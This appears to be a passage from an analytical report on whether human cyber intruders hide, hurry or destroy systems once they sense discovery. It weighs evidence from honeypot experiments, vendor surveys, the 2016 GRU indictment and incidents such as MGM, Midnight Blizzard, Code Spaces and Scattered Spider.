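Sobesto's next experiment suggested the opposite, but only weakly. It ran for 19 months on 2,914 honeypots, which had a surveillance banner, visible monitoring software, both or neither. Intruders launched 180 floods, all from ten machines that had some form of surveillance. About a quarter of the honeypots had no surveillance, so even if surveillance made no difference, there was roughly a 6% chance that all ten machines would have it. Sobesto also compared the number of floods per machine and found no significant difference.

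He also compared how long intruders took to launch their first attack, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing for early strikes. Neither the banner nor the software made a significant difference, but only 86 of the 2,914 machines launched any attack, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Many intruders may also not have known about the monitoring software, since the command that would have revealed it was used on only 17 of the 86 machines.

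### An administrator on the system

A logged-in administrator can close an account immediately, so their presence is a more serious threat than a banner. Remrey tested this at a large American university by varying how many other users appeared to be on a honeypot and whether they were administrators. When an administrator appeared to be present, intruders came back less often and spent less time on the machine.

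Remrey's result is the clearest sign of restraint in the honeypot research, and it involves something intruders look for. In an earlier Maryland experiment, Sobesto found that 95% of 39 attackers checked whether anybody else was on the machine. But administrators also log in for routine work, so an intruder who sees one knows that discovery is more likely, not that it has happened. Remrey's result suggests that some intruders leave before they have firm evidence that they have been noticed.

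### How far do the honeypot results reach?

The intruders were a mixture of people and programs, in unknown proportions. In the university press release *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion* (Roberts, 2014), Maimon says that the attackers were people sitting in front of a computer. But Sobesto found some sessions with the irregular pauses of human typing and others with the short, even gaps of a script, and couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Programs that ignore on-screen text would reduce the average effect of a warning, so its effect on people may be larger than the average. Some people may also have been unable to read Sobesto's banners, which were in English, since many of his sessions came from China, Romania and South Korea.

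The machines were also of little value to the intruders. Sobesto's machines held no bank documents or credit card numbers, and in his earliest experiment intruders mainly used them to install software for controlling networks of hijacked computers. About a third of the 2,914 machines in his surveillance experiment had no activity after the break-in, perhaps because the intruders had plenty of others. In the decision model above, an intruder with so little at stake has no strong reason to strike before losing access, whereas a ransomware crew that has spent weeks inside a hospital network has far more to lose.

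These experiments warned intruders but did not remove them. The legal banner followed a US government recommendation for ordinary computer systems, so an experienced intruder had probably seen many like it. An intruder who ignored the banner and came back the next day found the machine still online and the password unchanged. As Sobesto points out, this may have convinced some intruders that nobody was really watching. The experiments therefore show how intruders respond to a warning that isn't enforced, but give little idea of what they do when they see their accounts being closed one after another.

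### Professional testers

Experiments with professional red-teamers address the problem of skill but not the lack of real stakes. The Tularosa study, the study of warned and unwarned testers by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues described above, used a simulated network of 50 real machines and added 50 decoys for about half of the participants.

One measure was how often testers tried a well-known Windows exploit called EternalBlue against real machines. Without decoys, a monitoring tool detected an average of 3.87 attempts per tester in the unwarned group and 3.82 in the warned group. With decoys, the averages were 2.90 and 0.87. The warning made almost no difference without decoys, but it seems to have mattered a good deal when testers had some reason to believe it. A defender who bluffs about having decoys may therefore gain little unless intruders occasionally run into one.

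Warned testers also took longer to first target a real machine with a common attack tool, about 175 minutes compared with 129, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Together with their quick contact with decoys, this suggests that looking for the deception took time away from the attack. One tester reported wasting a lot of time on the search.

A more specific warning had a different effect in an earlier pilot study. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report that testers were slower to begin when the experimenters told them to expect decoys. An account published by USENIX, a computing association, describes testers who became more cautious and avoided machines running Windows XP, even though some real machines and some decoys ran it. In a later phase with no decoys, testers who had heard that there were some spent a lot of time trying to identify them. The same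 kind of suspicion may therefore make an intruder act faster or slower depending on how much the intruder thinks it knows, though the pilot and the main study also differed in other ways.

Testers in the Tularosa study had instructions to gather information without compromising future operations, which discouraged recklessness. The network had no human defenders, so testers never had to decide whether to rush an attack before someone cut them off.

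## How often do intruders cover their tracks, and is it a reaction to discovery?

Many intruders delete evidence whether or not they think anybody has noticed them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that evidence had been removed in about a quarter of the firm's 2025 cases and describes this as an ordinary way to avoid detection. At least one well-documented group also erased traces after it learned of an investigation. Nobody has good figures on how often that happens, because people who count deletions rarely record what the intruder knew.

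### What intruders remove and what survives

A computer keeps logs of events such as logins, program starts and connections to other machines. An intruder with administrator rights can clear these logs or switch logging off, and can delete the tools they brought in and the archives of data they prepared to steal. They can also change a malicious file's timestamp to match the harmless files around it, so that an investigator who searches for files created on the day of the break-in will miss it.

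Some intruders cover their tracks moments after entry. Carbon Black's *Quarterly Incident Response Threat Report* (2018) describes an attack on a property and investment firm where somebody opened a Word document labelled as an invoice. The document set off a chain of commands that downloaded a malicious program, ran it and then deleted the file. Nobody had noticed anything yet, so the deletion can't have been a reaction to discovery. Responders later copied the machines' memory to work out what the intruder was doing.

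The table shows how often Mandiant saw the main methods in 2025. A case can appear in several rows.

| What the intruder did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Removed evidence of any kind | 24.8% |
| Deleted files | 15.5% |
| Removed traces of a way back in | 5.1% |
| Cleared Windows event logs | 4.6% |
| Switched off Windows event logging | 4.4% |
| Altered timestamps | 3.2% |

The first row excludes switching off logging, which Mandiant counts separately. The true figures are probably higher, since an intruder who deletes evidence well may leave no sign of the deletion. Some of the intruders who removed their ways back in may have been leaving, as spies do when they dismantle their infrastructure.

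Intruders can delete only the records they can reach, so wiping a machine doesn't affect logs it has already sent to a separate server. Firewalls, internet providers and cloud companies also keep their own records. On Windows, clearing the security log creates a new entry recording that somebody cleared it. Mandiant advises organisations to copy logs to a central store and to set an alert for any machine that unexpectedly stops sending them, which may expose an intruder who wipes logs.

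Organisations keep the copies only for a limited time. Mandiant describes some that keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and even 360 days would be too short to cover the average intrusion with the BRICKSTORM backdoor. Security software on individual machines often keeps detailed activity records for only 7 to 30 days. A spy who waits long enough may therefore not have to delete any records.

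### Missing logs and wiped logs

A missing log may mean that an intruder wiped it, that the system discarded it on schedule, or that nobody ever collected it. Sophos (2023) found logs missing in nearly 42% of the attacks it handled from January 2022 to mid-2023. In 82% of those cases, or about 34% of all cases, the intruders had disabled or wiped the logs.

In Sophos' 2025 cases, logs were instead most often missing because they were unavailable, and cases where the system had not kept them long enough had doubled in a year. Firewalls accounted for much of the increase, since some keep logs for seven days by default and others for only 24 hours. Missing logs still affected a large share of cases, ranking second in Sophos' list of miscellaneous findings, behind weak login protection (59%) and ahead of unprotected machines (29%).

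The change doesn't show that intruders now wipe fewer logs, because the earlier figures came from emergency investigations alone, while 69% of the 2025 cases came from customers of Sophos' monitoring service. Still, an investigator who finds no logs today should check the retention settings before blaming the intruder. Missing logs also make it harder to establish what an intruder took. Sophos confirmed data theft in about 50% of ransomware cases and thought it possible in another 4%, and a lack of firewall logs contributed to most of that uncertainty.

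### Ransomware as cover

Ransomware can hide what an intruder did earlier. It may encrypt the logs, and staff who hurry to wipe and rebuild machines can destroy the remaining evidence. Because the ransomware seems to explain the break-in, investigators may also not look for a theft from months earlier. Many organisations now run dozens of virtual machines (simulated computers) on one physical server. Mandiant describes ransomware that encrypts the files holding these machines, which would also make any logs stored inside them unreadable.

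Tom Kellermann, who led cybersecurity strategy at Carbon Black, claimed in SC Media's *More attackers trying to sabotage incident response tactics* that intruders deploy ransomware after deleting logs and creating diversions. That sequence is weak evidence of a cover-up, because an ordinary extortionist would also clear logs and then encrypt files. Ransomware also reveals the break-in, so it can hide only the details. A spy who believed nobody had noticed would usually have no reason to use it. It makes more sense as cover for an intruder who expects to be discovered anyway.

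### The Carbon Black surveys

Carbon Black, a security company, began surveying professional incident responders in 2018 and produced the best-known figures on intruders who resist an investigation. It called this resistance "counter incident response". VMware later bought the company and continued the surveys.

| Survey | Who answered | Met resistance | Destructive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 37 firms | 46% of responders | At least 10% |
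| Late 2018 | 37 firms | 51% of incidents | 32% |
| Early 2019 | More than 40 firms | 56% of respondents | 31% |
| April 2020 | 49 people | 33% of respondents | – |
| September 2020 | 83 people | 82% of cases | 54% |

The first row combines Carbon Black's July 2018 report with the sample size from Dark Reading's *What the Incident Responders Saw*. The other rows come from Dark Reading's *Destructive Cyberattacks Spiked in Q3*, Carbon Black (2019), VMware's *Black Hat USA 2020* (2020) and VMware (2020).

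Carbon Black had a commercial interest in the answers because it sold software that monitors computers for intruders, and its reports recommended this kind of software. The firms in the early surveys were its partners and used its product, so the respondents were not a random sample of investigators. Their answers may still be accurate.

The percentages were also reported as shares of different things. In the first survey, 46% was the share of responders who had ever met resistance, so a firm that had seen it once in a hundred cases counted the same as one that saw it every week. Dark Reading reported the next figure, 51%, as a share of incidents, and Carbon Black later wrote that half of "incident response engagements" involved resistance. If the 51% was also a share of firms, the increase was from 17 firms to 19. Carbon Black (2018) reported 113 investigations that quarter, so if each of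 the 19 firms had met resistance in one investigation, the share of investigations would have been about 17%.

The 2020 figures are even harder to reconcile. In April, a third of respondents had met resistance from intruders, but in September respondents reported it in 82% of cases. At that rate, nearly every responder should have met resistance, and intruders are unlikely to have changed so much in five months. The surveys probably asked different questions of different people. We can't tell from the series whether resistance rose or fell.

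Much of what the surveys counted as resistance may not have been a reaction to discovery. VMware's *Countering a Home Invasion* lists tactics such as clearing logs, disabling malware scans and masquerading (making malicious activity look legitimate), but intruders do all of these before anybody has noticed them. In April 2020, VMware found that log destruction made up 50% of the resistance and diversion 44%. If those are shares of the roughly 16 people who had met any resistance, they represent about eight and seven people.

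Asking responders what they have seen also makes rare behaviour look common, because a responder who handles dozens of cases a year can answer yes after seeing it once. In VMware's 2021 survey, according to CybersecAsia, nearly 60% of respondents had observed intruders manipulating timestamps. Mandiant found altered timestamps in 3.2% of its 2025 cases. The years and samples differ, but both figures could easily be right.

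### Did destructive attacks triple in 2018?

The real rise in destructive attacks between two quarters of 2018 may have been smaller than the reported jump from 10% to 32%, which looks like the strongest evidence that intruders had become more hostile to investigators. The first figure was a minimum, since responders told Carbon Black that victims experienced such attacks "at least 10% of the time". The category was also broad. Dark Reading described it as including deleting or encrypting data, destroying logs and backups, and causing outages, so it could cover both ordinary ransomware and track-covering.

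Dark Reading also cautioned that the cause of the attacks was unclear. They might have been a response to political tension, since many came from China, Russia and North Korea, or intruders might have been making increasingly punitive attempts to hide their tracks after being discovered. Kellermann favoured the idea that intruders act more harshly when defenders respond more conspicuously, but he thought politics might explain some of the attacks. Neither explanation would apply to extortionists who had planned from the start to encrypt files.

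A larger survey from the same autumn provides a rough check on the level, but not the trend. *It's Awfully Noisy Out There* (Bromiley, 2018) reports on 452 security professionals surveyed for the SANS Institute, a training organisation. Attacks aimed at damaging systems were not among the five most common components of the breaches they had dealt with, and the fifth, insider threats, was at 30%. Security vendors also sponsored this survey.

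Oliver Tavakoli, the chief technology officer of the security company Vectra, interpreted Carbon Black's results differently. He told SC Media that intruders often wipe their traces before any response begins, partly to slow the development of automated defences so that a method keeps working against other victims. He had also seen intruders react to discovery, for example by moving elsewhere in the network when a security team starts collecting data from a machine, but he thought aggressive responses were less widespread than Kellermann believed.

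### Telling routine from reaction

A deletion that follows a tip-off may be habit rather than a reaction. For example, an intruder that routinely clears logs on one day in five would have a 20% chance of clearing them on the day after a tip-off, even if it never saw the tip-off. To tell the difference, investigators would have to know how often the intruder deleted things before the tip-off, which is difficult when the deleted records are the evidence.

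A change of habit is more informative. If an intruder has only ever deleted its own installation files, but clears every log on every machine it has touched an hour after a mass password reset, it has probably realised that it has been noticed. The same is probably true if it deletes the particular files investigators have just copied. The best evidence is records of what the intruder read, searched for or wrote to its colleagues, but these come from outside the victim's network and investigators seldom get them.

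Experiments avoid this problem by assigning warnings at random. Smith's honeypot study did this and found no significant difference in file deletion between intruders who were warned and those who weren't, but too few intruders typed anything for the study to rule out a difference.

### The Democratic Party intrusions of 2016

One espionage case does include evidence of what the intruders knew. In *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), a grand jury in the District of Columbia charged 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The charges cover break-ins at the Democratic National Committee (DNC) and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which supports candidates for the House of Representatives. The officers allegedly entered both networks in April 2016. The main events that followed, with approximate dates, were these:

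- **13 May:** The intruders cleared the event logs on a DNC computer.
- **May:** Both committees became aware of the intrusions and hired a security company, which the grand jury calls Company 1.
- **31 May:** One of the officers, Ivan Yermakov, searched for information about Company 1 and what it had published about X-Agent and X-Tunnel, two of the group's tools.
- **1 June:** The intruders tried to delete traces of their presence on the DCCC network with CCleaner, a widely available clean-up program.
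- **14 June:** The DNC announced through Company 1 that Russian government hackers had broken in.
- **20 June:** The intruders deleted logs, including the login history, from the server they used to control X-Agent. They also spent more than seven hours trying to reconnect to X-Agent on the DCCC network, where Company 1 had disabled it.

The clean-up on 1 June is the strongest example of a reaction. The grand jury describes it as a response to Company 1's efforts, and the searches show that the intruders knew who was investigating them. Coincidence is possible but not very likely. If the three dated deletions had fallen at random over the 39 days, there would be about an 8% chance of one on any given day, though the intruders may have made others that the grand jury doesn't list.

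How they learned about Company 1 is unclear. They were recording the keystrokes and screens of committee staff, and stole thousands of DNC emails between 25 May and 1 June, so they may have read that they had been discovered.

The deletion of 13 May looks more like routine. The grand jury gives no trigger for it and says only that the committees learned of the intrusion "in or around May", so the deletion may have come before or after anyone noticed. The deletion of 20 June is ambiguous. It came on a day when the intruders were struggling to regain access, but the grand jury lists it with the routine track-covering. It also removed records from the intruders' own rented server, and those records would matter mainly if investigators seized or searched the server. The same group apparently deleted evidence both out of habit and in response to an investigation.

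The intruders also reacted by creating false evidence. After the 14 June announcement, they invented Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker, to undermine the claim that Russia was responsible. On the afternoon of 15 June, somebody using a GRU server in Moscow searched for several English phrases. That evening, Guccifer 2.0's first post appeared, containing many of them. The motive for the post is clearer than for any of the deletions, because it directly answered Company 1's public statement.

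Spies can erase their traces in order to stay in a network. The grand jury describes the intruders' clean-up as one of several measures to keep their access, and a Linux version of X-Agent stayed on the DNC network until about October.

Investigators reconstructed the operation almost day by day despite the deletions. According to Packet Storm's *How They Do It GRU Hackers Versus US Elections*, the case drew on service providers' logs, records of traced Bitcoin payments, other forensic evidence and material from intelligence agencies. The intruders could not have deleted most of this evidence.

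The same indictment describes a second reaction. Emptywheel's *The Russian Hack* (2018) points out that another of the officers, Anatoliy Kovalev, deleted information in response to an FBI alert that warned potential victims about the hacking of a state's server. Emptywheel notes that the indictment leaves open whether he was responding to press coverage of the alert.

These are prosecutors' allegations, not court findings, and they concern state officers who were investigated unusually thoroughly. They show that some intruders erase evidence because they have been discovered, but not how common this is.

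Investigators saw removed evidence in 24.8% of cases in Mandiant's 2025 figures. This is a rough upper limit on how often they saw intruders remove evidence in reaction to discovery, and the real share is probably much smaller because so much deletion is routine. To narrow it down, investigators would have to record the dates in each case when defenders noticed the intruder, when defenders first did something the intruder could see, and when the intruder deleted evidence. They would also need some sign that the intruder had understood what it saw.

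## Do intruders speed up when they sense discovery?

Writers on hurried intruders often conflate three claims. The first is that an individual intruder rushes when it realises somebody has noticed it. The second is that intruders in general have become faster because defenders have become better at detecting them. The third is that attackers rush to use a software flaw when it is about to become public or has just become public. The evidence is good for flaws that have just become public. It is much weaker for the individual intruder, where the best-documented case is ambiguous.

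### MGM Resorts

In September 2023 a ransomware group called ALPHV attacked MGM Resorts, a casino and hotel company, and then published its own account of the timing. *AlphV responds to MGM incident and sloppy reporting* (Dissent, 2023) reproduces the statement in full. According to the group, it had been in the network since Friday 8 September. MGM discovered the group capturing passwords on servers connected to Okta, a service that manages employees' logins, and shut down a related set of servers. On Sunday MGM took other important systems offline, and that night it blocked all access to Okta. On Monday the group ran ransomware on more than 100 hypervisors, the programs that host virtual machines.

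The group seems to have encrypted MGM's systems more to make the company answer than to act before losing access. The order of events also fits an early strike, since the group says it deployed no ransomware until MGM began shutting systems down. But it also says it waited a day and tried to contact MGM before encrypting anything, and intruders who thought they were about to lose their access would have had little reason to wait. The group believed that MGM had tried to evict it and failed, and it claimed it still had the highest administrator rights in Okta and in MGM's Microsoft cloud.

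The group was still demanding money when it published this account. By claiming that it waited and that MGM's staff acted hastily, it makes itself look patient and shifts some of the blame for the outage to them. The group also doesn't say what it would have done if MGM had noticed nothing. An extortion group would probably have encrypted the files anyway, perhaps later and more widely.

### What the gangs wrote in private

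Messages between gang members could be better evidence than a public statement, because the members were not writing for their victims. In February 2022 somebody, probably a Ukrainian researcher, leaked the internal messages of Conti, the gang whose ransomware had hit Ireland's health service. *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022), by the threat-intelligence firm KELA, covers conversations about almost 100 victims. It sets out the usual steps of an attack, from breaking in to researching the victim, setting a price and negotiating. Those steps include no separate plan for a victim that notices the attack early.

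That omission is weak evidence, because KELA worked mainly from one chat system, Jabber. Towards 2021, Conti had moved most of its talk about hacking particular companies to another, Rocket.Chat, and KELA used only some of those messages. A decision to hurry would most likely be in the Rocket.Chat messages. Other researchers have used the leak to study ransom payments, money laundering, discussion topics and the gang's structure, according to *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (2026). Few seem to have studied what prompted Conti to encrypt on a particular day.

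Another leak, in February 2025, exposed about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a gang with roots in Conti. *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* (Tologonov and Fokker, 2025) describes how one member alerted an employee by accidentally logging in to a computer the employee was using. The member then used ChatGPT to write a message assuring the employee that a professional check of the network was under way. The member tried to hide the intrusion rather than speed it up, although one puzzled employee is a much smaller threat than a security team that has begun closing accounts.

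The Black Basta gang seems to have responded to better defences mainly by changing its methods. When security software caught some of its tools, its leader told a programmer to rewrite them in another language. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) includes a translated conversation from May 2024 in which two members complained that hacking had become much harder since 2020. They agreed that they needed to find new ways in but didn't talk about striking sooner.

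These few exchanges come from a very large record, so they can't show that the gang never hurried. A researcher could test this more directly by finding the attacks in which members mentioned detection and comparing their speed with the gang's normal pace, which was already fast. Kroll's *Black Basta* puts the gang's typical time in a network at two to three days. KELA reconstructed a 2023 attack on a Brazilian company that took two days from break-in to ransomware, according to SecurityWeek. A two-day attack therefore doesn't suggest that this gang was hurrying. The three days at MGM don't look unusual by that standard either, though a different gang was responsible.

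### Has better detection made intruders faster?

Ransomware crews became much faster in the early 2020s, at least in the cases one security firm handled. Secureworks' *Ransomware Dwell Time Hits Low of 24 Hours* (2023) reports that the median time from entry to ransomware fell from 4.5 days to less than a day in one year. In a tenth of cases, the crews took under five hours. The table shows these figures alongside Mandiant's, which measure the time until somebody detected the intrusion.

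| What the firm measured | Year | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to ransomware (Secureworks) | 2021 | 5.5 days |
| Entry to ransomware (Secureworks) | 2022 | 4.5 days |
| Entry to ransomware (Secureworks) | 2023 | Under 1 day |
| Entry to detection, ransomware cases (Mandiant) | 2025 | 9 days |
| Entry to detection, all cases (Mandiant) | 2011 | 416 days |
| Entry to detection, all cases (Mandiant) | 2023 | 10 days |
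| Entry to detection, all cases (Mandiant) | 2025 | 14 days |

Secureworks thought the fall was "likely due to" criminals wanting to lower their chance of being detected, since defenders had become much better at spotting the preparations for ransomware. Computer Weekly opened its report by presenting this informed guess as fact, and quoted the more careful wording further down.

Even if the guess is right, it describes criminals who hurry because they expect to be detected, not because they have seen a sign of it. A group that plans every attack to take a day may not be able to go much faster when it sees signs that it has been noticed.

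*Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of a leaked database from another ransomware gang, gives the explanation some support. It describes faster lateral movement in successive versions of the gang's software as a deliberate response to defenders' countermeasures. But a gang would have reason to build faster software even if defenders weren't watching, because it could attack more victims in a month.

Better detection could also shorten the median time to deploy ransomware without making any crew work faster. Suppose 40 crews out of 100 need a day and the other 60 need a week. If they all succeed, the median is a week. If defenders instead stop 48 of the slow crews before they encrypt anything, 40 fast attacks and 12 slow ones remain, and the median falls to a day.

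Specialisation is another possible cause, since one group now typically hands over to the next in seconds instead of hours. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes this to groups that work together directly and install the second group's malware during the first infection. But a handover that is about eight hours shorter can hardly explain most of a fall of more than three days.

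Specialisation also makes it harder to decide when an intrusion began. In the Brazilian case, KELA concluded that malware had stolen the password from a technical support employee in March 2023, about seven months before the two-day attack. A firm would record this intrusion as very slow if it counted from the password theft, but very fast if it counted from the October break-in.

Automation also saves time. Mandiant describes crews that use a victim's own management tools to run ransomware on thousands of machines immediately. It also reports that criminals and state hackers use AI to speed up their attacks, although it doesn't consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

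Median dwell time can also fall when ransomware becomes more common, because ransomware reveals the intrusion. Suppose every spy stays for 120 days before detection and every ransomware crew stays for five. If ransomware grows from 40% to 60% of cases, the median falls from 120 days to five, even though neither group has changed its pace. But this explains little of Mandiant's current figure. Ransomware made up only 13% of its investigations in 2025, and excluding those cases lowers the share of intrusions discovered within a week only from 41.5% to 40.5%.

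Much of the long fall in dwell time since 2011 probably happened because defenders found intruders sooner. In 2011, outsiders alerted the victim in 94% of Mandiant's cases, but by 2025 victims found the evidence themselves in 52%. That part of the fall is not evidence of how fast the intruders were working.

Mandiant's latest figures don't show ransomware crews getting faster. The share of ransomware intrusions that came to light within a week fell from 56.5% in 2024 to 48.1% in 2025. Among all cases in which the attackers themselves told the victim, the median dwell time rose from five days to seven. That median is more useful here than the overall one because the attackers chose when to reveal themselves. Mandiant also writes that ransomware operators have "collapsed" dwell times from year to year, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

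Over the same year, the share of ransomware intrusions that victims discovered themselves rose from 30% to 41%. If better detection makes crews hurry, they should have become faster. This is weak evidence against Secureworks' explanation, because it covers only one year of one firm's cases and the mix of gangs may have changed.

### The Exchange break-ins of 2021

In January 2021 attackers were using previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, against what appeared to be a few targets. Microsoft learned of the flaws on 5 January, according to ReliaQuest's *Microsoft Exchange Server exploit what happened next*. In mid-February it planned to disclose them on 9 March, SearchSecurity reported. Break-ins surged in late February, and Microsoft brought the patch forward to 2 March.

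The surge looks like a rush to use the flaws before the patch closed them, as the "use it or lose it" argument predicts. The attackers can't have been reacting to the 2 March patch date, because Microsoft chose that date in response to the surge. They might have learned the original date, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

Break-ins could also have risen because more groups obtained the means to carry them out. Dark Reading's *Multiple Attack Groups Exploited Microsoft Exchange Flaws Prior to the Patches* reports that the security company ESET found several groups using the flaws before the patch came out, and concluded that they had not worked out the method by studying the patch. ReliaQuest dates the activity of a group called Tick to late February, LuckyMouse's to the day before the patch and Winnti's to hours before it. If each group had just acquired the method, the total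 would have jumped even with every group working at its normal pace.

The two explanations may be connected, since a leak could have given several groups both the method and the news that a patch was coming. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found six different passwords in web shells (small scripts that let an intruder back into a server) from this period, another sign that several groups were involved. One of the passwords, seen on 28 February, was "orange", possibly a reference to the researcher who may have first discovered the flaw. If so, at least one attacker knew about his work before Microsoft published anything.

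Attackers rushed to exploit the Microsoft Exchange flaws after the patch came out. Paganini (2021), in *Researchers warn of a surge in cyber attacks against Microsoft Exchange*, reports that the security firm Check Point saw attempts to use the flaws double repeatedly within 24 hours. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Exchange Server attack escalation prompts patching panic* cites KrebsOnSecurity figures showing that at least 30,000 US organisations were affected. Many more attackers knew about the flaws once they were public, and they had to act before administrators installed the patch. Yoshikawa and colleagues found that Black Basta's members also discussed how to exploit new flaws within days of disclosure.

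Most of these attackers were looking for new victims and had not necessarily been noticed in any network. Their behaviour shows that attackers hurry when an opportunity is about to end for all of them. An intruder who is tipped off after weeks in one hospital's network faces a different choice, because they can still hide and have work there to protect.

### Midnight Blizzard

Microsoft's experience in 2024 is closer to that choice, because it involves one group and one victim that had publicly revealed the intrusion. Microsoft detected Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-sponsored group, in its corporate systems on 12 January and began trying to shut it out, according to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024). The company published an account of the attack on 19 January (ITPro, *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code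 and internal systems*, 2024).

Microsoft wrote in *Update on Microsoft actions following attack by nation state actor Midnight Blizzard* (2024) that Midnight Blizzard increased some parts of its attack in February by as much as ten times compared with January. Its example was password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts. January is an awkward baseline because it includes days before the detection and days after the public announcement.

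The group had at least two reasons to increase its efforts. Microsoft was trying to deny it further access, so it may have needed new ways in. The group had also stolen emails containing passwords and other secrets, and it used information from the emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems. Customers had shared some of these secrets with Microsoft, which was warning those customers as it found them, so the group could expect the secrets to stop working soon.

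The Midnight Blizzard case is better evidence of hurrying after discovery than the MGM case, and the stolen secrets were plainly losing their value. But Midnight Blizzard was trying to gain or regain access, not launching a half-prepared attack with access it still had. We also can't separate the effect of the public announcement from that of Microsoft's efforts to evict the group, because both came within a few weeks.

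### What does hurrying cost the intruder?

A hurried intruder might reach fewer machines, be easier to detect and miss the backups. If so, defenders could benefit when an intruder strikes early, but there are few measurements of these effects.

Secureworks assumed that faster attacks reach fewer machines. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals can go from click to compromise in less than a day*, it argued that criminals had turned to simpler, quicker operations instead of encrypting large companies across many sites. The trade-off is plausible, but measuring it would require comparing how many machines fast and slow crews encrypted. Hypervisors may have weakened the trade-off, since an intruder can disable many virtual machines by encrypting one host. ALPHV attacked more than 100 of these hosts three days after it says it entered MGM's network.

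A fast attack can still destroy the backups. Mandiant describes crews that frequently gain administrative control within hours, and others that wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage. In one 2025 case, a ransomware group began working in the network about two hours after another group's malware had infected it, then stole terabytes of data and destroyed the backups before encrypting anything. These examples don't show how often backups survive when a crew has to cut its preparations short.

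An extortionist can also hide an incomplete theft by lying. KELA found that Conti often claimed to have stolen more than it had. The gang took only 8 GB of files from Helen Keller International, a health charity, but claimed a larger amount and secured a ransom of $1.15 million. The bluff may not always work. Conti asked for $1 million over files stolen from a law firm, but settled for $300,000–400,000 after a member complained that the files were few and mostly old. KELA doesn't describe either theft as hurried, but a crew that had to stop copying early could lie in the same way.

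There is more evidence that hurrying makes intruders easier to notice. Microsoft could see the increase in Midnight Blizzard's password attempts. The surge in Exchange break-ins led it to release the patch a week early, so the attackers lost a week in which every Exchange server was still vulnerable. A single group could not have prevented this by holding back, because the other groups' break-ins would still have alerted Microsoft.

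## When does a noticed intruder destroy systems?

Several intruders have destroyed data or settings after defenders tried to remove them, but it's harder to show that the defenders' actions caused the damage. The evidence of cause is strongest for two employees who began deleting US government databases as soon as their employer dismissed them. It is weakest for an Iranian attack on Albania's government, where the intruders wiped disks after defenders responded but had probably planned to do damage anyway.

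### Code Spaces

Code Spaces stored source code for software developers and ran its service on Amazon's cloud. On 17 June 2014 somebody flooded its servers with traffic. The company then found messages with a Hotmail contact address in the Amazon control panel it used to manage its machines and storage. When it wrote to the address, the person demanded a large fee to stop the flood. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the company's account of what followed.

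Staff realised that the extortionist could log in to the control panel. They found no sign that the intruder had entered the machines themselves, which required private keys the intruder didn't have. But anyone with enough control of the panel could delete a machine without logging in to it.

The staff changed the panel's passwords, but the intruder had already created several spare logins and, on seeing the company try to recover the account, began deleting things at random. By the time the company regained control, the intruder had deleted every disk snapshot, storage bucket and machine template, along with some of the live disks and machines. The incident lasted 12 hours.

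Customers could still export all the code they had stored with Git and some of what they had stored with Subversion, an older system for tracking changes to code. But the company had lost all its backups and all the disks that held its databases. It announced that it would stop trading because it could not afford the recovery and the refunds, and because it had lost its credibility.

This intruder had left messages for the company to find, so being noticed can't have provoked the deletion. The company's attempt to evict the intruder is a more likely trigger. The spare logins show that the intruder expected such an attempt, but the random deletion looks more improvised than planned. Deleting the data also made payment less likely, since a company that has just lost its business has little reason to pay to stop a flood of traffic.

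However, the company's notice is the only first-hand account, and it covers 12 hours in a few sentences. In it, the company doesn't say whether it had refused to pay or whether the intruder had threatened to delete anything. An extortionist who had given up on the money might have deleted the data even if nobody had changed a password.

Code Spaces had advertised a "full recovery plan", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Code Spaces Demise Exposes Cloud Security Failings*. The company's notice lists "offsite backups" among the losses, so the intruder must have been able to reach at least some of them. Keeping backups offsite doesn't protect them from an intruder who can delete them from the same account as the originals.

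### Scattered Spider

In late May 2025 Scattered Spider, a loose group of hackers known for tricking help desks, broke into an organisation that the security firm ReliaQuest did not name in its report (summarised in The Hacker News, 2025). One intruder phoned the help desk, posed as the chief financial officer and persuaded staff to reset the officer's login. The group used that account to reach the organisation's virtual machines, copy a database of account credentials and take more than 1,400 secrets from a password vault. It also gave administrator roles to accounts it had compromised.

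The security team then detected the intruders, and the two sides fought over the Global Administrator role, which gives control over an organisation's Microsoft cloud accounts. The fight ended only when Microsoft restored the organisation's control. Once detected, the intruders also deleted groups of firewall rules, which disrupted normal business. ReliaQuest called this a "scorched-earth" strategy that put speed ahead of stealth.

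Detection probably did cause the deletions, because the intruders had tried to stay hidden until then and deleting firewall rules would have given them away. But the victim may still have been better off than if nobody had noticed. Leyden (2025) reports in *Anatomy of a Scattered Spider attack* that the intruders took some sensitive data but never deployed ransomware, which had probably been their plan. Rewriting firewall rules is usually much faster than rebuilding thousands of encrypted machines, which Ireland's health service had to do.

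Leyden describes the deletions as an attempt to disrupt the business and hinder the response. If so, the intruders were deleting things partly to keep their access, not only to do damage as they left. An intruder with that aim has less reason to continue once it clearly can't keep its access, but one who wants revenge may continue as long as any login works.

Scattered Spider doesn't always react this way. *The FBI wrote down the Scattered Spider playbook* (Cardiet, 2026) summarises a US criminal complaint about another break-in that month, at a luxury retailer that the FBI calls Company F. On about 12 May, callers persuaded the help desk to reset employees' logins, and within about three hours the intruders controlled three accounts, two of them belonging to IT administrators. They copied at least 77 gigabytes of data over three days and then tried to deploy ransomware. The security team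 stopped the ransomware and eventually evicted the intruders.

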